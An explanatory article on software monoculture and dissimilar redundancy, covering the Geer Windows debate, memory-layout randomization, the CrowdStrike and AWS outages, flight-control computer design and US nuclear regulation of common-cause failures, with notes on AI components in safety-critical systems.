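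Many AI failures do not spread. A triage model that ranks patients on beta blockers too low doesn't pass that error to the model at the next hospital, so mixing models would not bring the thousandfold reduction that mixing crops brings. Only the portfolio effect applies, which makes the national total of misjudged patients vary less but does not lower its average. Mixing could slow an attack that does spread, such as malicious text that one AI agent passes to the next, if some of the agents resist it.

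Brands of triage software that share a foundation model or training data can share a hidden weakness, as the seed brands of 1970 did. A buyer can ask suppliers about the model and the data, but suppliers will not know about some shared weaknesses, just as seed companies did not know about the effect of the Texas cytoplasm. Back-to-back testing can reveal some of these weaknesses, as an accidental comparison with Pioneer's unconverted hybrid did in Indiana.

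The maize breeders' practice of keeping reserves also applies to AI. A hospital that kept a different model on standby would not get the steadier overall results of using both at once, but it could switch to the second model within hours, as long as staff can interpret its scores and the supplier still maintains it.

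## The dispute over software monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the farming idea of monoculture to Microsoft Windows, comparing the world's computers to a farm that grows only one crop. They cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that its market share was above 97%. All seven co-authors worked in computer security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had long criticised Microsoft, published the paper.

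### The case against a single operating system

Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society in two ways. It could hit a unique and indispensable computer, such as one that handles emergency calls, or it could spread by itself from one ordinary computer to the next. Experts could guard the few indispensable machines, but nobody was guarding the ordinary ones, and most of their owners knew little about security. The Nimda and Slammer worms (programs that copy themselves across a network) had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Spare computers with those weaknesses would not have helped, so Geer and colleagues concluded that society needed different kinds of computers.

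They doubted that patches could solve the problem. Microsoft had issued 39 in the first eight and a half months of 2003, about one every six days. Many home users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems hesitated to install patches that might stop a service. When Slammer struck, a patch for the weakness it exploited had been available for six months.

They also accused Microsoft of making Windows hard to leave. Microsoft's applications worked with Windows through complex, undocumented interfaces, so rivals struggled to build replacements. Anyone who exchanged documents with Microsoft Office users needed Office too.

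Their estimate of Microsoft's flaws was much weaker, because they did not count any flaws. They took Microsoft's operating systems to have four to six times as much code as competing ones, assumed that flaws grow with the square of the amount of code, and concluded that Microsoft's had 15 to 35 times as many flaws.

Geer and colleagues opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company because they thought this would create two monopolies. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on other operating systems. They also suggested that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and claimed that this limit would eliminate the monoculture risk.

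A country's hospitals could meet that limit in two ways. Every hospital could run Windows on half its computers and Linux on the other half, or half the hospitals could run only Windows and the rest only Linux. If Windows failed, the first arrangement would leave every hospital with half its computers working, and the second would leave half the hospitals with none. The better choice depends on whether a hospital can treat patients with half its computers.

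Geer was chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake, which dismissed him over the paper. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, @stake said he had published it without approval and that it contradicted the company's views. In *Monoculture on the Potomac*, the technology writer Udell (2003) agreed that the Windows monoculture was a security risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". According to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, a packed audience sided with Geer when he later debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at a computing conference.

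### Why two systems may be little better than one

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven co-authors, later found three flaws in the argument, which he described in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). One is that computers running the same software differ far more than genetically identical potatoes do. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings or patches. These differences are also a kind of diversity, so the example shows that counting operating systems misses much of the diversity that already exists, not that diversity is useless.

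He also thought diversity would be harder to manage than the argument implied. A company that runs Windows on half its computers and Linux on the rest needs expertise in both, and experts who concentrate on one system may secure it better than less expert staff can secure two. RedMonk, an analyst firm, similarly argued that staff who had only needed to watch for weaknesses in Windows would have to watch for them in both systems. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reported another analyst's advice that companies not take the debate as a reason to diversify.

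Schneier's third objection was that two operating systems, or routers from three vendors, provide very little diversity. South American farmers, by comparison, traditionally grew hundreds of varieties of potato. If an attacker can break two operating systems, every computer is exposed in a population split evenly between those two, but only 2% are exposed in a population split evenly among a hundred. But few organisations could maintain a hundred operating systems.

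A second system also may not slow a worm enough to help defenders. Suppose a worm tries addresses at random, and the number of infected computers doubles every minute when every computer is vulnerable. The worm reaches about a million computers in 20 minutes. If half the computers run a different system, half the worm's attempts fail, so the number doubles every two minutes and the worm takes 40 minutes to reach a million. The extra 20 minutes won't help defenders who need a day to respond, but half the computers will keep working unless the worm can also attack the second system.

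### Attacks on configuration, technology and trust

In 2007, the US Air Force was moving towards desktop computers that all ran nearly the same software. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop for the Air Force on the security risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the findings separately for three kinds of attack.

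| Attack on | Weakness that the attacker exploits | Effect of uniform software | Effect of varied software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A bad setting, or an unsafe program that a user installed | Helps, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully | Hurts, because staff must get many configurations right |
| Technology | A programming or design error by the software's maker | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere | Helps, because one attack works only on some computers |
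| Trust | A system designer's wrong assumption about which computers to trust | Leaves the misplaced trust in place | Can hurt, because the attacker can pick the easiest computer to enter |

Suppose staff configure each of a network's 100 computers separately, with a 2% chance of making a dangerous mistake on each one. The chance that at least one computer has such a mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If experts instead prepare one configuration for all 100, with the same 2% chance of a mistake, the chance that the network is exposed is only 2%, but a mistake would affect every computer.

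Participants believed attacks on configuration were the most common but had no data to confirm it. They expected attackers to target technology and trust once those easier openings closed. A capable government might also be holding subtler attacks in reserve, so the attacks defenders saw were a poor guide to later ones. Participants advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops while preparing defences against the attacks that would follow.

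Attacks on trust are a particular problem for varied networks. Computers inside an organisation's network often trust one another more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who breaks into any one of them can reach the others. The workshop recommended redesigning such networks so that each user, program and computer has only the access it needs.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) called the conventional view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading. They recommended combining uniform software with automated diversity, which varies each running copy without anyone having to write a second program.

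### One program, many memory layouts

Computers store a program's instructions and data at numbered addresses in memory. In one common attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites a neighbouring value that determines which instruction runs next, replacing it with the address of harmful code. If every copy of the program uses the same addresses, one attack works on all of them. Address space randomization counters this by placing parts of the program at random addresses when the computer loads it. An attacker who guesses the wrong address usually crashes the program, often within two to four instructions, instead of taking control.

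If there are 256 equally likely layouts, an attack that guesses one of them takes over about 3,900 computers in a million and crashes the program on most of the others. With 65,536 layouts, it takes over about 15. An attacker who can keep trying against one computer needs about 128 guesses on average if the layout stays the same after each crash, and 256 if it changes each time. Adding possible layouts or blocking repeated attempts helps more against such an attacker than reshuffling the same 256.

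With automated diversity, the maker still maintains one source program, so one patch corrects every copy. This avoids most of the extra work that Schneier and RedMonk objected to. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz describe a stronger form, in which cloud computers generate a different copy of the software for each user to download. Almeida and colleagues found that language models can also produce varied programs cheaply. But each of those programs has its own source code, so a patch for one may not fit the others.

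Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add this kind of diversity to Windows Vista. Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Microsoft had accepted that identical copies were a danger, but it did nothing to bring Windows closer to the 50% limit.

Randomizing the memory layout does not change what a program calculates, so a program that lets the wrong user see a file will do so under any layout. Two copies of the hospitals' triage model with different memory layouts will both rank a patient on beta blockers too low. The technique also does not correct bad settings or misplaced trust, and according to the workshop report it did not cover interpreted languages, which another program translates as they run. The protection depends on keeping the layout secret, but the memory contents that a computer saves after a crash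 can reveal it.

Giving each copy of a program a different layout also turns many break-ins into crashes. An office worker can usually restart a crashed program, but a military commander or a hospital may need it to keep running. Makers also find it harder to diagnose faults when the copies differ. The workshop found no good way to measure how much protection a given amount of variety provides.

### When a firm gains from a second platform

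A second operating system can reduce the time computers spend out of service, even if it does not reduce the number that fail. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, modelled a firm that divides its computers between two platforms. Some attacks exploit weaknesses in only one platform, and others exploit weaknesses that both share.

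Let *N* be the number of computers, *x* the share that run platform 1, and *π* the chance that an attack disables a vulnerable computer. Attackers strike platform 1 at a rate of *a* per year and platform 2 at *m* times that rate, where *m* depends on the platforms' market shares. Adding up the three types of attack gives:

Expected failures per year = *aNπ*(*x* + *m*(1 − *x*))

If both platforms attract attacks equally often (*m* = 1), the total is *aNπ* however the firm divides its computers. If platform 2 attracts fewer attacks, the firm minimizes failures by moving every computer there. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk a popular product carries because more attackers target it and infections can spread to more machines. Each new buyer raises that penalty slightly for existing users but has little reason to consider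 the harm to them.

Splitting a firm's computers between two platforms shortens outages because fewer computers need repair at once. Suppose a firm has 100 computers, its technicians can repair one every six minutes, and each platform suffers one attack a year that disables every computer running it. With one platform, all 100 fail together, and the last waits ten hours for repair. With two platforms of 50 computers each, 50 fail on each of two occasions, and none waits more than five hours.

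| Arrangement | Computers that fail in a year | Total hours out of service |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 100 | 505 |
| Two platforms with no shared weakness | 100 | 255 |
| Two platforms, where half the attacks on each also work on the other | 100 | 380 |
| Two platforms with no shared weakness, each with its own repair team of half the size | 100 | 510 |

Total downtime therefore halves, though just as many computers fail. According to *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, a firm can gain from a second platform even if it cares only about its average loss, whereas the portfolio effect alone would only make its losses steadier. Chen and colleagues also showed that a firm that dislikes risk does better with a mix when the two platforms are attacked at similar rates.

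The bottom row of the table supports RedMonk's objection. If each technician can repair only one of the platforms, half the staff have nothing to repair after an attack, and the saving disappears. The firm would also have to pay for training, licences and testing, and would lose some of the convenience of compatible computers. In this example, the second platform saves at most 250 computer-hours a year, so the firm should buy it only if that time is worth more than the added expense and inconvenience.

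Shared weaknesses further reduce the gain from diversity, and buyers may not know about them. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* points out that products from different makers can share vulnerabilities. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found in a mathematical model that correlated weaknesses reduce the effort an attacker needs, and reduce it more when the programs have more vulnerabilities. Mixing two poorly made products is therefore a less effective defence than mixing two good ones.

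### CrowdStrike and the limits of market share

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the large economic and social effects to the fact that many CrowdStrike customers run critical services.

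The update was a file of settings for the Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks on each computer. The file referred to 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it went past the end of its list in memory and crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributed the crash to the combination of a checking program that allowed for 21 values, a sensor that did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list, and the lack of a test in which the 21st value mattered. Earlier updates using the same feature, which CrowdStrike had released in February, had worked as expected, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Those updates accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor had never needed to read it.

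CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) reports that the sensor's fault crashed the kernel, the core of Windows. The failure therefore needed two shared layers, Windows and Falcon. More than 99% of Windows machines kept working, and so did computers that ran Falcon on other operating systems, because the faulty file was for Windows. A regulator who measured only the market share of operating systems would have seen a large risk in Windows and none in CrowdStrike. Measuring CrowdStrike's share of Windows machines would have shown its product on fewer than one in a hundred. Neither figure shows how many airlines or hospitals ran Falcon on nearly all their computers.

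Geer's idea of mixing operating systems would have helped an airline that ran Falcon on both Windows and Linux, since its Linux machines would have stayed up. An airline could also have used a different security product on half of its Windows computers. Installing both products on every computer would have added risk, because either could crash it. Randomized memory layouts gave no protection, because every copy of the sensor made the same mistake and the crash itself was the harm.

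The single supplier could quickly stop sending the file, but computers that kept crashing could not easily download a correction, so Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update. The delay resembles the repair queue in the firm with 100 computers, except that thousands of firms needed technicians in the same week.

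CrowdStrike could have limited the damage without a second product by sending the file to a few customers first. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Staggered updates make the population of computers temporarily diverse, since most still run the previous version while a few run the new one. They give less protection against an attacker, who can choose the timing, and they delay urgent security patches.

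### Three copies of one program at Amazon

On the night of 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost its DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia. Many other AWS services depended on DynamoDB. The database was out for almost three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the following afternoon.

AWS later traced the failure to the software that updates DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Three copies of an updating program ran independently, each in a different group of data centres, so that the loss of one group would not stop the updates. That night, one copy ran unusually slowly. It checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it installed the list, another copy had installed a much newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. The other copy then began a routine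 clean-up and deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. Engineers had to restore the address by hand.

This failure required redundancy, because a single copy of the program would have had no other copy's work to overwrite. Three differently written programs might have failed in the same way if they had followed the same rules for taking turns, since the fault was in those rules. AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. Its other regions had therefore been running the same flawed design, but the timing that triggered the failure had not occurred there.

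A customer with a standby in another AWS region could have kept working, because the regions shared a design but did not fail at the same time. A standby with a different cloud company would also have protected against a fault that hit all of AWS at once, but the customer would have needed staff who understood both clouds.

Geer and colleagues suggested insurance for risks that nobody could remove, but shared suppliers make it harder to provide. As *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains, the failure of one technology can affect many insured firms at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a serious outage in a year. If the outages are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the clients depend on one cloud region, and only its failure causes their outages, the insurer will have no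 claims in most years and 1,000 in about one year in a hundred. The average is still ten a year, but the insurer must hold enough money to pay 1,000 claims at once.

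## Rules on dissimilar backup systems in aircraft and nuclear plants

Cloud customers decide whether to pay for a second design, but makers of airliners and owners of nuclear plants must convince a regulator that one defect won't disable every copy of a critical system. Aviation regulators mostly accept evidence that the maker developed the software with great care. The US nuclear regulator long required a backup with a different design as well, but since 2023 it has also accepted other arguments.

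### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Under European rules, a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The FAA added the single-failure condition to the matching US rule in 2024.

Regulators take "extremely improbable" to mean about one in a billion per flight hour, a figure that comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that allowance.

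Identical copies can satisfy both conditions where the danger is wear or accidents. Regulators class a design mistake, such as a software defect that every copy shares, as an error rather than a failure, and don't ask makers to estimate its probability. They instead set how carefully developers must work, from level E for software that can do no harm to level A for software that could cause a catastrophe. In principle, a maker could therefore run the same level A program in every flight computer, but Airbus and Boeing both added some dissimilarity to their fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces.

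### What differs in three flight-control systems

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), the type whose software Airbus withdrew in 2025, and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs). Each computer has a control half that sends commands and a monitoring half that checks them. The halves run different software, and the computer shuts itself off if they disagree by too much. Both types can move the elevators, which pitch the aircraft. Only the ELACs move the ailerons, which roll it, but if both ELACs fail, the SECs can still roll it with the spoilers, panels on top of the wings. If all five computers fail, the pilots still have mechanical links to the rudder and the tailplane.

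Boeing's 777 followed in 1995 with three primary flight computers. Each has three channels that run the same program on different processors. Boeing had planned to have separate teams write different programs. According to its engineers, the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that answering them destroyed the teams' independence, and Boeing decided to put the effort into one good program. Pilots can also switch off the primary computers and have simpler electronics pass their commands straight to the control surfaces.

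NASA's Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four ran the main flight software, and the fifth ran a backup program that another company had written. The backup could fly the ascent and the return to Earth but could not run a whole mission.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Motorola in the ELACs, Intel in the SECs | Intel, Motorola and AMD in every computer | The same in all five |
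| Compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions | Different for each processor | Three, for one source program | Very likely the same, since both programs used one language |
| Programs and teams | Four programs, from different teams | One program, from one supplier | Two programs, from IBM and Rockwell |
| Function of the backup | Overlaps with the main computers, with fewer surfaces | Direct control without the computers' protections | Ascent and return only |
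| What stays common | Airbus's functional specifications, flight sensors | Source code, requirements, flight sensors | Hardware, language, many requirements |

Each arrangement protects only against defects in the parts that differ. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing away from Perth pitched up without a command and slowed until the stall warning sounded. Australian investigators traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. One of its six accelerometers had failed years earlier, and when another failed that day, a software defect let the unit use data from the first one again. All nine lanes of the primary flight computers received the same wrong data, so their different processors did not prevent the upset.

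On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Space Shuttle's planned first launch, its backup computer failed to synchronise with the four main computers, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. A small timing error in the main software, which had about a one-in-67 chance of arising each time the computers started, had made the backup ignore some of their data. The main computers could have flown the Shuttle without the backup. No crew had to switch to the backup in 135 missions, so its only visible effect on the programme was that delay. That record doesn't show that the backup was a poor investment, because NASA bought it to protect against a failure that might occur once in thousands of flights.

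### Why the software standard does not require a second version

RTCA, a US organisation in which industry and regulators write aviation standards, published the software standard DO-178B in 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, in 2011. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for a level A program. Engineers must trace every piece of code to a requirement and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a decision with four yes-or-no conditions, this means testing at least five of the 16 possible combinations.

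Both editions treat dissimilar software as an optional extra, which makers usually add after completing the ordinary verification. Mistakes in work the teams share before they separate, such as writing the requirements, can end up in every version. According to the standard, the degree of dissimilarity, and so of protection, is "not usually measurable." Knight and Leveson's experiment also showed that separately written versions can fail on the same inputs. RTCA also warns that comparing versions makes total loss of the function more likely, since a comparator can shut down channels over a brief disagreement.

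Makers can still earn some credit for diversity. Guidance from the engineering society SAE allows a function whose failure would be catastrophic to use two independently developed parts at level B instead of one at level A. But a level B program has 69 objectives, so two programs have 138, compared with 71 for a single level A program. Independent reviewers check fewer of the level B objectives, which saves some work, but probably not enough to offset the cost of a second program.

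### Three primary computers fail in Taipei

The Airbus A330 has three identical primary flight computers and two secondary ones of a different design. On 14 June 2020, all three primary computers shut down almost together as a China Airlines A330 touched down on a wet runway at Taipei's Songshan airport.

Taiwan's Transportation Safety Board found that every primary computer had worked as designed. As on the A320, each had a control half and a monitoring half, which ran on slightly different timing. At touchdown, the computers switch from rules for flight to rules for the ground. On this landing, the two halves of the first computer were unusually far out of step when they switched, just as the pilots were pressing the rudder pedals. The two halves' rudder commands differed by more than the limit, and the computer shut itself off. The remaining primaries took over in turn under the same conditions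 and also shut themselves off.

The secondary computers then took control, and the pilots could still steer the aircraft. But the spoilers that press the wheels onto the runway after landing, the thrust reversers and the automatic brakes all depended on the primary computers. The pilots noticed that the aircraft was not slowing and braked as hard as they could. The aircraft stopped about ten metres before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

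Airbus told the investigators that this was the first such event in about 8.7 million flights by A330s and A340s with this type of rudder control. If the chance is one in 8.7 million per landing, a test programme of 10,000 simulated landings would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. Airbus changed the software to keep the two halves closer together and to make the comparison more tolerant at touchdown.

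A fourth identical primary computer would very likely have shut down as well. The secondary computers, which had a different design, prevented a total loss of control, but Airbus had designed them to keep the aircraft flying rather than to stop it on a runway. A buyer of a dissimilar backup therefore has to ask which of the main system's functions it covers and in which phases of operation.

A backup also helps only if something detects that the main system is wrong. In October 2008, a motion-sensing unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers brief false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The primary computers had a filter for such spikes, but it could not handle two spikes that arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The aircraft pitched down sharply, injuring more than a hundred people. The primary computers had not detected a fault in themselves, so the secondary computers did not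 take over.

### The four points of the US nuclear policy

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant owners to assume that the shared software has failed and work out what would happen next. Its concern about common-mode failures predates digital controls. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) recounts that in 1969 the agency's predecessor asked reactor makers to look for such failures in their designs. Federal design criteria call for two independent systems to control the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, and one must use control rods.

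In 1993 the NRC's commissioners set out four points on digital systems in SRM-SECY-93-087, a memorandum replying to a staff paper. They replaced the points in 2023 through a similar memorandum, SRM-SECY-22-0076. The table paraphrases the older text from slides the NRC presented in 2022 and the newer text from a memo to staff, Veil (2023), *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

| Point | Policy of 1993 | Policy since 2023 |
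|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the plant's layers of defence and its diversity, and show that they deal adequately with common-cause failures | The same, in a depth that matches the risk significance of the system |
| 2 | Analyse each assumed common-cause failure in every event covered by the plant's accident analysis, with realistic assumptions | The same, or a risk-informed analysis, or both |
| 3 | If the failure could disable a safety function, provide a different means of performing that function or another one | Show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or matters little to risk. Provide a different means if it is significant and nothing else proves adequate |
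| 4 | Provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the safety computers and different from them | The same, or another approach if the plant is equally safe |

"Risk-informed" means that the owner may use estimates of how often accidents happen, alongside other evidence, to decide how much protection the plant needs against a fault. Before 2023, Point 3 required a different means of protection wherever a shared fault could disable a safety function, however rare the accident.

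The dissimilar backup does not have to meet the quality rules for safety equipment as long as it is good enough to work when needed, and operators can do its job by hand if they have time. When the commissioners approved the 1993 policy, they dropped their staff's demand for safety-grade manual controls and turned the demand for hardwired controls into general guidance.

The National Research Council reviewed the policy for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1997. Its committee, which included Nancy Leveson, agreed that the NRC should go on treating common-mode software failure as credible. But it found no generally effective way to evaluate the diversity of two programs that do the same job, and advised against relying on different languages, teams or suppliers. It preferred different hardware, different operating systems and functional diversity. For example, one system might shut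 down the reactor when pressure rises and another when the neutron count rises, so that a mistake about pressure can't affect both.

The NRC later sponsored a method, published in 2010, for scoring a system's diversity. NRC reviewers still may not accept the score as the sole evidence of diversity, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

### The industry's case against mandatory diversity

In April 2022, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, set out its objections in a letter and white paper, Campbell (2022), *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*. A dissimilar system requires more equipment, engineering and maintenance, and the institute said the cost and complexity kept utilities from replacing obsolete controls with better digital ones. One utility had reported that digital upgrades cut emergency shutdowns linked to its feedwater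 and turbine controls by 74% to 95%.

Those figures come from equipment in constant use, where faults soon become apparent. A reactor protection system is on standby nearly all the time, so a defect may appear only during an accident, when the system is needed. The reductions are good evidence that digital controls wear out and drift less than older ones, but they do not measure the risk of a shared design fault.

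The institute's stronger argument was about requirements. It cited research that found errors in system requirements to be the leading contributor to events at nuclear plants. Two designs built from the same wrong requirement will both pass their tests. Campbell proposed hazard analysis instead, in which engineers search systematically for ways a system could behave unsafely. In trials, teams using these methods had found design defects they hadn't been told about. He did not say how many defects such teams miss, and he accepted that diversity and hazard analysis complement each other. Functional diversity partly addresses his objection because the two systems work from different requirements.

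Campbell also claimed that the complexity of diverse systems had contributed to errors behind aircraft accidents. Comparisons between channels caused trouble in both the Shuttle's launch delay and the Taipei landing. But in Taipei the channels that disagreed were two halves of the same computer, and the separate secondary computers kept the aircraft under control.

In Dorman (2022), *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, NRC staff asked the commissioners to allow risk-informed arguments, including for plants with no dissimilar automatic backup. They refused to let applicants argue that careful design had made a digital common-cause failure improbable, because there was too little experience to estimate its probability reliably. They proposed that applicants use a deliberately pessimistic probability instead.

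The staff also wanted to keep Point 4's manual controls unchanged, because operators need them to run critical functions by hand after a digital failure. The commissioners instead let applicants propose an equally safe alternative. The NRC's independent advisers had found the staff's proposal reasonable but stressed the value of manual backups that do not depend on software. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022) lists the ways software adds new kinds of shared failure, such as a processor that locks up silently.

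The institute raised probabilities again when the staff drafted new instructions for reviewers. It objected that the draft pushed applicants to assume a failure probability of 1, which would distort the results when added to other pessimistic assumptions, such as those about fires. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, staff replied that the data did not support best estimates, but that reviewers could accept a pessimistic value below 1 with good justification. They agreed to list a watchdog timer as an example of an alternative to diversity. Such a timer moves equipment to its safe position if the main software stops responding, and must not depend on that software. Staff also softened a draft requirement that someone independently confirm every hazard analysis as "correct and complete". An applicant now has to show that the analysis is sufficiently correct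 and complete.

### One assessment, step by step

Branch Technical Position 7-19 contains the instructions for NRC reviewers, and Revision 9, from May 2024, updated it to match the new policy. A utility might want to replace the ageing analogue equipment that shuts down its reactor with four identical digital channels, any two of which can trigger a shutdown.

The reviewer first considers how important the system is. Reactor shutdown belongs in the highest category, so the utility must provide a detailed assessment. A chiller that cools the control room would need a less rigorous one, because staff have other ways to keep the room cool and can shut down the plant if necessary. If the utility connects two systems, the reviewer applies the standard for the more important one to the connection.

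The utility may then try to rule out the shared fault altogether. It could build the four channels to two different designs, each able to do the whole job. The designs must not share a power supply, memory, communication modules or even a maintenance tool whose failure could affect both. Alternatively, the utility could test the software with every combination and every sequence of inputs, but this is realistic only for very simple devices. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, which would take about 17 minutes to test at a thousand a second. Testing every pair of successive combinations at that rate would take about 35 years.

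If the utility can't rule out the fault, it has to go through the events in its accident analysis one at a time, assuming that all four channels fail to act. It may use realistic starting conditions, because the NRC considers such a failure less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. The table gives four invented results.

| Event while all four channels fail to act | What limits the harm | Basis for accepting it |
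|---|---|---|
| The main feedwater pumps stop | An older shutdown system with different equipment | An existing system that the same fault can't disable |
| A small pipe leaks | Operators shut down the reactor in 10 minutes and have 30 | Manual action that trials have shown to be feasible and reliable |
| Power rises briefly | The reactor settles without a shutdown | Consequences within the limits |
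| A large pipe breaks | Nothing acts in time | None, so the utility needs a new backup or a risk argument |

The operators' action counts only if their controls connect beyond the point that the faulty software can affect. To accept the consequences of an event expected during a plant's lifetime, the reviewer needs evidence that any release of radiation stays within 10% of the dose guideline and that the cooling circuit stays intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline, but the circuit and the containment building must hold.

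Suppose that the large pipe breaks once in two million years. If the utility assumes that the digital system always fails after such a break, the chance of core damage rises by 0.5 in a million a year. NRC guidance treats an increase below one in a million a year as very small, so the utility has a good case for not buying a second design, provided that enough safety margin and other defences remain. If the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, the same assumption adds 100 in a million a year. To get below one in a million, the utility would have to show that the digital system fails on less than 1% of demands, and NRC staff don't yet trust such estimates for shared software faults. The 2023 policy therefore lets plants go without a second design mainly where the accident is very rare or its harm is limited, and not simply because the software is good.

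The utility also has to assume that the fault makes the equipment act when it shouldn't. A partial false start can be worse than no start, because if one emergency cooling channel starts while the displays show that all have started, operators may need longer to understand the problem.

### Changes since 2025 and the treatment of AI

The NRC has since moved further towards risk-based arguments. In December 2025 it proposed adopting a newer engineering standard for safety systems (*Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, 2025). Designers would be required to address common-cause failures, but the standard's list of ways to do so would only be guidance. In March 2026 the commissioners affirmed a voluntary licensing route for new reactors that makes estimates of accident probability central to classifying safety equipment, according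 to *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026), an article by a K&L Gates lawyer. In July, Power Magazine described a proposed overhaul that would extend such methods across licensing.

The data this approach needs remain limited. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) lists common-cause failure among the challenges in assessing digital controls. A companion paper, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), attributes the problem to limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures. The NRC has widened the use of probabilities while its own researchers report that one of the most important, the probability of common-cause failure, is hard to estimate.

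Neither of the usual ways of proving quality suits AI components. DO-178C's coverage tests are of little use for checking a neural network, because its code mostly performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. A handful of tests can execute every line, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can trace to a requirement. The exhaustive testing in the nuclear guidance is also infeasible for a model that takes images or text as input.

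Aviation regulators are writing separate rules for AI and starting with limited uses. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that stop learning before certification from those that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not for more autonomous systems. ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a practice for run-time assurance, in which a simple, fully verified monitor watches a complex function and switches to a simple backup when the aircraft nears a limit. This is dissimilar redundancy in which only the monitor and the backup need full proof of quality. It works when engineers can define the limit, such as a minimum height or speed.

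In joint principles for AI published in 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada advised designers to consider how an AI component could fail and to design the system around it to limit the consequences. This resembles the method in Branch Technical Position 7-19, which does not require knowing how often the software fails. A hospital could apply the method to a triage model by assuming that the model ranks every patient on beta blockers too low, then checking whether a nurse's examination or a simple rule on blood pressure would identify those patients in time.

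### Where each regime demands a different design

| | Airliners | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Shared software defect | Makers follow the strictest development process and do not estimate its probability | Owners assume that it occurs and analyse the consequences |
| Where the rules call for a different design | Nowhere by name | Two reactivity control systems, manual controls (or an equally safe alternative), and backups for significant faults that have no other answer |
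| Where proof of quality is enough | Level A software, in principle even in every flight computer | Devices simple enough to test exhaustively, and less important systems |
| What a different design mainly does | Keeps the aircraft under control after the main computers stop | Shuts down and cools the reactor, or lets operators do so |

The aircraft and nuclear rules differ partly because a reactor can shut down when its channels disagree, and an aircraft in flight can't. On an aircraft, every extra comparison between computers can disable one that the pilots need.

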